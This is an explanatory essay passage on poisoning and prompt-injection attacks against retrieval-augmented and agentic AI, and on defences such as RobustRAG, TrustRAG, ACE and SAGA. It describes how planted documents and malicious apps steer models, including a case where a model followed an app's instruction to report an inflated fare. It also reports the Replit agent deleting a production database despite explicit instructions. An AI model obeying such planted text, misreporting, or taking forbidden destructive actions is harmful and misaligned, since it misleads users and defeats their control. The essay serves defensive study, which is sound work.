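Press reports suggest that live services are vulnerable too. Underhill (2026) reported in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* that researchers had influenced AI answers by manipulating public web pages. Antipov (2026) reported in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?") that AI search could give more weight to ordinary users' comments than to reliable sources.

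AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that is devoted to data poisoning. It also reports that misinformation groups got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Search summaries usually draw on pages fetched when the user searches, so this was probably poisoned retrieval, though the article describes it as poisoning the models. This one case does not show how often such efforts succeed.

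### Defences

In the benchmark, a general filter for unnatural text lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62 to 60 per cent and did no better against most other attacks. Legitimate documents vary so much in style that it is hard to choose a cutoff, even though Phantom's computed passages don't read like normal writing.

A more specialised check may work better. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, Pathak and Sharma (2026) screened documents as they entered a collection and caught 91 per cent of those made with HotFlip, the technique behind Phantom's first stage. The check also wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of harmless documents, which would be more than 80,000 passages in a collection as large as MS MARCO.

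Another defence, RobustRAG, resembles the voting among servers in Nita-Rotaru's earlier field. The language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and the system combines the answers, so one planted passage can corrupt only one of five answers. Chaudhari and colleagues note that RobustRAG has provable guarantees, but expect it to make the system slower and less useful. In the benchmark it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 31 per cent, but accuracy under attack was only 43 per cent, compared with 82 per cent with no attack or defence. Planted texts filled most of the top five places, which made it hard for the correct answer to win the vote. RobustRAG should work better against a single planted document.

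The most effective defence in the benchmark, TrustRAG, discards suspicious clusters of passages and tells the model to use its own knowledge as well. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5 per cent, with accuracy of 68 per cent. But it often discarded every passage, even when all were harmless, which makes a system hard to poison but removes most of the benefit of looking things up.

A more selective system, FLARE, retrieves documents only when the model's confidence in its answer is low. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 11 per cent, with 65 per cent accuracy. Of the ten language models in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was markedly more resistant than the others, though still vulnerable.

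Attack success rates can hide the harm a defence does. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. They found that defences stopped some attacks but sometimes introduced the attacker's answer themselves. Which defence performed best could depend on how the researchers judged success.

Chaudhari and colleagues also suggest controlling who can add documents and recording where each one came from. With these controls, nobody has to recognise the attacker's text. But signing documents requires a trusted authority to issue the keys, and it is unclear who that would be. Strict rules also leave the model with fewer documents to use. A company can probably apply these controls to its own files, but a chatbot that searches the open web will keep reading pages from strangers, so its designers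 also need to limit what a planted document can make it do.

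## Defences that assume part of the system is compromised

Filters miss some false records and planted documents, and some participants in a large network will be malicious. Nita-Rotaru's recent designs limit what untrusted data, apps and AI agents can do once inside a system. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so they still apply even if an attacker fools the language model.

These designs suggest that she would want defenders to put such limits first, but there is some evidence against this inference. In her 2025 talk she calls model-level defences the first line of defence and says that systems need both kinds. She may also design such limits mainly because they suit her background in networks.

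### A trusted app misled by another

The idea appears in earlier work unrelated to language models. *Cross-App Poisoning in Software-Defined Networking* (Ujcich, Jero and colleagues, 2018), which Nita-Rotaru co-wrote, studies networks in which a central program, the controller, tells the switches where to send traffic. Apps add functions to the controller and share its data. One app might track each computer's location on the network but have no permission to change routes, while another reads those locations and sets the routes. If an attacker takes over the tracking app and enters a false location for a computer, the routing app will send that computer's traffic to the attacker.

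Both apps have stayed within their permissions, so checking permissions does not reveal the attack. Ujcich and colleagues found openings for this attack among the 64 apps that come with ONOS, a popular controller, even after cutting each app's permissions to the minimum. Their defence, ProvSDN, records which app supplied each piece of data and what later used it. It can then block a route change that the routing app bases on data from a less trusted app. ProvSDN added an average of 17.9 milliseconds to the creation of a new routing rule. Someone still has to decide which apps may influence which others, because the routing app relies on other apps for location data.

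An AI agent is vulnerable to the same trick because it has the user's permissions and reads text from sources the user has no reason to trust.

### Planning before reading

Many agents alternate between planning and acting. The language model picks an app, reads what the app returns and decides what to do next, so the app can influence that decision. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each app separately but still shows the apps' output to a managing model. They asked it to compare fares from two ride apps, MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide. QuickRide returned an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, and the model followed it. In another test, the planner left MetroHail out because QuickRide's description instructed it to.

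ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) assumes that the attacker fully controls one or more of the user's apps, including their descriptions. For example, the calendar app might be malicious when a user asks ACE to find the first free hour on Thursday and email it to Bob. ACE writes the whole plan before it reads anything from an app.

A language model first writes an abstract plan. It sees the user's request and, optionally, a trusted description of the setting, but no information about the installed apps. It invents the apps it would like to have and combines them in a short program, written in a restricted form of Python:

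```
hour: int = FindFreeHour(day="Thursday")
SendEmail(to="bob@example.com", text=f"Free at {hour}:00")
```

ACE then looks for installed apps that can do these two jobs. It discards apps with unrelated descriptions, and a language model decides separately whether each remaining app fits each job. A calendar app that describes itself as the only one worth using can't get a rival rejected this way, though the model may still accept the calendar app itself. In the first version of *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) say that if several combinations of apps would work, the system prefers one that needs fewer privileges and breaks ties at random.

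Before running the plan, ACE checks where information would go. Every piece of data carries labels such as "personal" or "financial", and anything computed from it inherits them. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on *x*, then:

*L*(*x* combined with *y*) = *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*), and an app with clearance *C* may receive *x* only if *L*(*x*) ⊆ *C*

In the example, the free hour is personal data, which the email app is cleared for, so the plan passes. ACE would refuse to run a plan that emailed the user's bank details through the same app.

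Finally, ACE runs each app in its own container, a closed-off environment with only the permissions the app needs. Apps can't exchange data directly, so a trusted program called the orchestrator carries data between them and checks that each result has the right type. If the calendar app returns an order to send the user's bank statements to a stranger, the orchestrator rejects it because the plan requires a whole number. Even if the plan had allowed text, it contains no step that opens bank statements or emails anyone except Bob, so the only effect would be a strange email to Bob.

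### How well ACE works

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which an app's output contains a malicious instruction. The attacker's chosen app never ran. ACE's planner never receives the instruction, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. StruQ, a defence that trains the model to separate instructions from data, let 7 per cent of the attacks through, although the researchers could test it only on a small model.

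In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, an attacker's app ran three times. Each time, the app's description suited the user's task, so Li and colleagues do not count these runs as security failures. That is reasonable in a test of injected instructions, but the runs also show that ACE will use a malicious app if its description fits the task.

ACE called a suitable app in about 84 to 85 per cent of the InjecAgent cases when GPT-4o did the planning, and in about 60 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. These tests do not check whether the final answer is correct. A third benchmark does, using tasks that take several steps:

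| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o with o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a word with one tool | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Type a word with 26 tools, one per letter | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Answer questions from a database | 81% | 86% | 67% |
| Average time per request | 11–20 s | 12–21 s | 20–48 s |
| Average cost per request | $0.01–0.55 | $0.01–0.27 | $0.01–0.49 |

The 26-tool task takes the longest because ACE has to compare many invented apps with many installed ones. According to Nita-Rotaru's slides, ACE with GPT-4.1 took about 12 seconds on the one-tool task and IsolateGPT took 39, but the figures come from separate studies. All the models tested are well behind the best of late 2026, and a better planner should complete more tasks. The main results include scores only for ACE, so they don't show how many tasks the same models would have completed without it.

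### Who may contact an agent

ACE protects one user's agent from that user's own apps. *SAGA*, a paper by Georgios Syros, Anshuman Suri, Nita-Rotaru and others, deals with agents that belong to different people and contact one another. Its central service, called the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents.

A user registers under a verified identity, which is meant to stop agents from signing themselves up and to make it hard for one person to pose as many people. The user then registers each agent, signs its details cryptographically and writes a policy on who may contact it. The user also uploads one-time keys, and the policy sets a quota of these keys for each permitted contact.

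In the paper's example, agent C's policy gives 15 keys to Alice's calendar agent, 10 to any other calendar agent at Alice's company and 25 to the company's remaining agents. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules but gets 15 keys because the most specific rule applies. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys.

When Alice's agent wants to reach agent C, it asks the Provider, which checks the policy, hands over one key and reduces the quota by one. The two agents then use the key to agree on a secret through a method called Diffie-Hellman. Agent C has a one-time secret number *a* and has published *g*ᵃ mod *p*, the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by a large prime *p*. Alice's agent has a long-term secret *b* and has published *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each raises the other's published number to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same result:

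(*g*ᵇ)ᵃ mod *p* = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ mod *p*

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the published numbers are 8 and 19, and both agents get 2. Real systems use numbers so large that an eavesdropper can't compute the secrets from the published values. SAGA uses a version based on elliptic curves.

Agent C uses the shared secret to encrypt an access token and sends it to Alice's agent. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and Alice's agent must attach it to every message. The Provider isn't involved again until the token runs out. If each token allows ten requests, 15 keys allow 150 requests. An attacker who hijacks Alice's calendar agent can't send more than that unless C's owner raises the limit, and the owner can block the agent before it reaches the limit.

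The team checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that analyses cryptographic protocols in a mathematical model. According to Nita-Rotaru's slides, the attacker in this model can read, change, replay and invent any message on the network. They checked that tokens stay secret and that agents can verify the identity of the Provider and of one another. These guarantees assume an honest Provider and do not cover whether a correctly identified agent is telling the truth.

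In tests with the two agents and the Provider on three different continents, SAGA added only 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and about six minutes. According to an estimate in the slides, a Provider with its database split into ten parts could support up to 300 million agents. That assumes each agent needs one new key a day, so if every agent dealt with ten others, the figure would be nearer 30 million. It also assumes tokens last 24 hours, which would give a hijacked agent up to a day to misuse one. Tokens that expire sooner are safer but mean more work for the Provider.

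Nita-Rotaru says in her slides that SAGA does not aim to prevent prompt injection or control what an agent's code does. If someone hijacks a trusted colleague's agent, the hijacked agent can still send malicious requests within its quota. Users can block a rogue agent from contacting their own agents, but only its owner can deactivate it, and a malicious owner has no reason to do so. SAGA therefore only partly meets one of the goals in her talk, the ability to stop rogue agents.

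### If the Provider is compromised

SAGA protects against dishonest agents but relies on an honest Provider. This gap is odd given Nita-Rotaru's two decades of work on systems that tolerate dishonest servers, and she returned to it about a year later. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) show that an attacker inside the Provider could skip the identity check and admit agents that nobody can trace to a person, or discard a user's request to shut an agent down. The attacker could also give extra keys to an agent that has used up its quota, and steal passwords and email addresses.

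Running the Provider on several servers, as the SAGA team proposed, doesn't solve this. Their method, Raft, needs 2*f* + 1 servers to survive the failure of *f*, but it assumes that a failed server merely stops. The 3*f* + 1 rule described earlier covers servers that lie. Laws and colleagues compare four remedies:

| Design | How it works | Performance compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA-BFT | Servers vote on every operation | About 1% of the throughput |
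| SAGA-MON | The operator searches network, machine and database logs for misbehaviour | About 95% of the throughput |
| SAGA-AUD | Users' auditing agents send test requests and check the answers | About 85% of the throughput |
| SAGA-HYB | Only the most sensitive agents get voting servers | As little as twice the delay |

The throughput figures are for the most common type of request. If the number of agents fell by the same proportion as throughput, a Provider that voted on everything could support about three million agents, compared with the earlier estimate of 300 million.

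Monitoring and auditing need far fewer resources, but they detect an attack only after it has begun, which is too late for stolen passwords, and they may miss an attack that is rare or brief. Laws and colleagues say that SAGA-BFT prevents all the attacks, but voting alone can't stop a corrupt server from copying data it already holds, so private information needs further protection, such as encryption. The hybrid is probably the most practical choice for a large system, if someone can identify the sensitive agents in advance.

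ACE's security also depends on trusted components, in this case the orchestrator and the containers that hold the apps. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might break out of a container or learn secrets indirectly by observing the host machine, but they leave both attacks out of scope.

### What users give up

ACE is safe from injected instructions because it decides what to do before it reads anything. That makes it a poor fit for requests such as "read my manager's email and do what she asks", where the right steps depend on the text. A plan can include conditions and loops, so ACE can handle "if I am free at three, accept the invitation", but the plan has to cover the possibilities in advance. Li and colleagues reply that their planner wrote complex programs for the database questions, and that the trusted description of the setting can fill in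 missing context. They leave multi-request conversations and groups of apps designed to work together for future work.

The information check also requires the user to label the sensitivity of each request and data source. If the user labels bank details wrongly, ACE won't detect a leak. The 2025 version cites research on inferring suitable privacy settings automatically, but an error by that software could cause the same leak. When no permitted combination of apps exists, ACE stops with an error, even if the user would have accepted the risk.

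SAGA's contact rules involve a similar choice. A narrow policy blocks a new client's agent, while one that admits everybody at a large company also admits any hijacked agent there. *SAGA* also mentions that attackers might trick users into adding them to a policy. The system can then only limit the number of requests until the user notices.

### False answers that break no rule

If the malicious calendar app returns 15 when the user's first free hour is 11, ACE will email Bob the wrong time, even though the type and label are correct and the plan is the one the user wanted. In a plan with a condition, a false value can also determine which branch the system follows, though it can't add a new branch.

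False documents cause the same problem. A planted document of the kind used in Phantom shouldn't be able to make ACE send an email that isn't in the plan, but a well-written false document can still lead to a wrong answer. If an app uses its own language model to summarise the document, a hidden instruction might also distort the summary. SAGA doesn't protect against this either, because it controls who may send a message and how often, but doesn't examine the contents. Neither paper claims to solve it.

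Filtering and model training can make false answers less common. TRIM, the defence from the 2018 regression study, removes records that fit badly with the rest. A system could do something similar by comparing the calendar app's answer with a second calendar. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions inside documents. These defences matter most when the answer itself does the harm. For example, a poisoned model could recommend the wrong dose of warfarin without breaking any access rule, although a separate limit could stop software from giving an extreme dose without a doctor's approval.

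The argument for putting limits first is that filters and training sometimes fail, and some failures do serious damage. Laws and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 that let a malicious email extract private data without the user clicking on anything. They also describe an incident with no attacker, in which an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's entire production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. Better training might have made this less likely, but denying the agent permission to delete the database would have prevented it whatever the cause. That restriction would also have made the agent less useful for legitimate maintenance.
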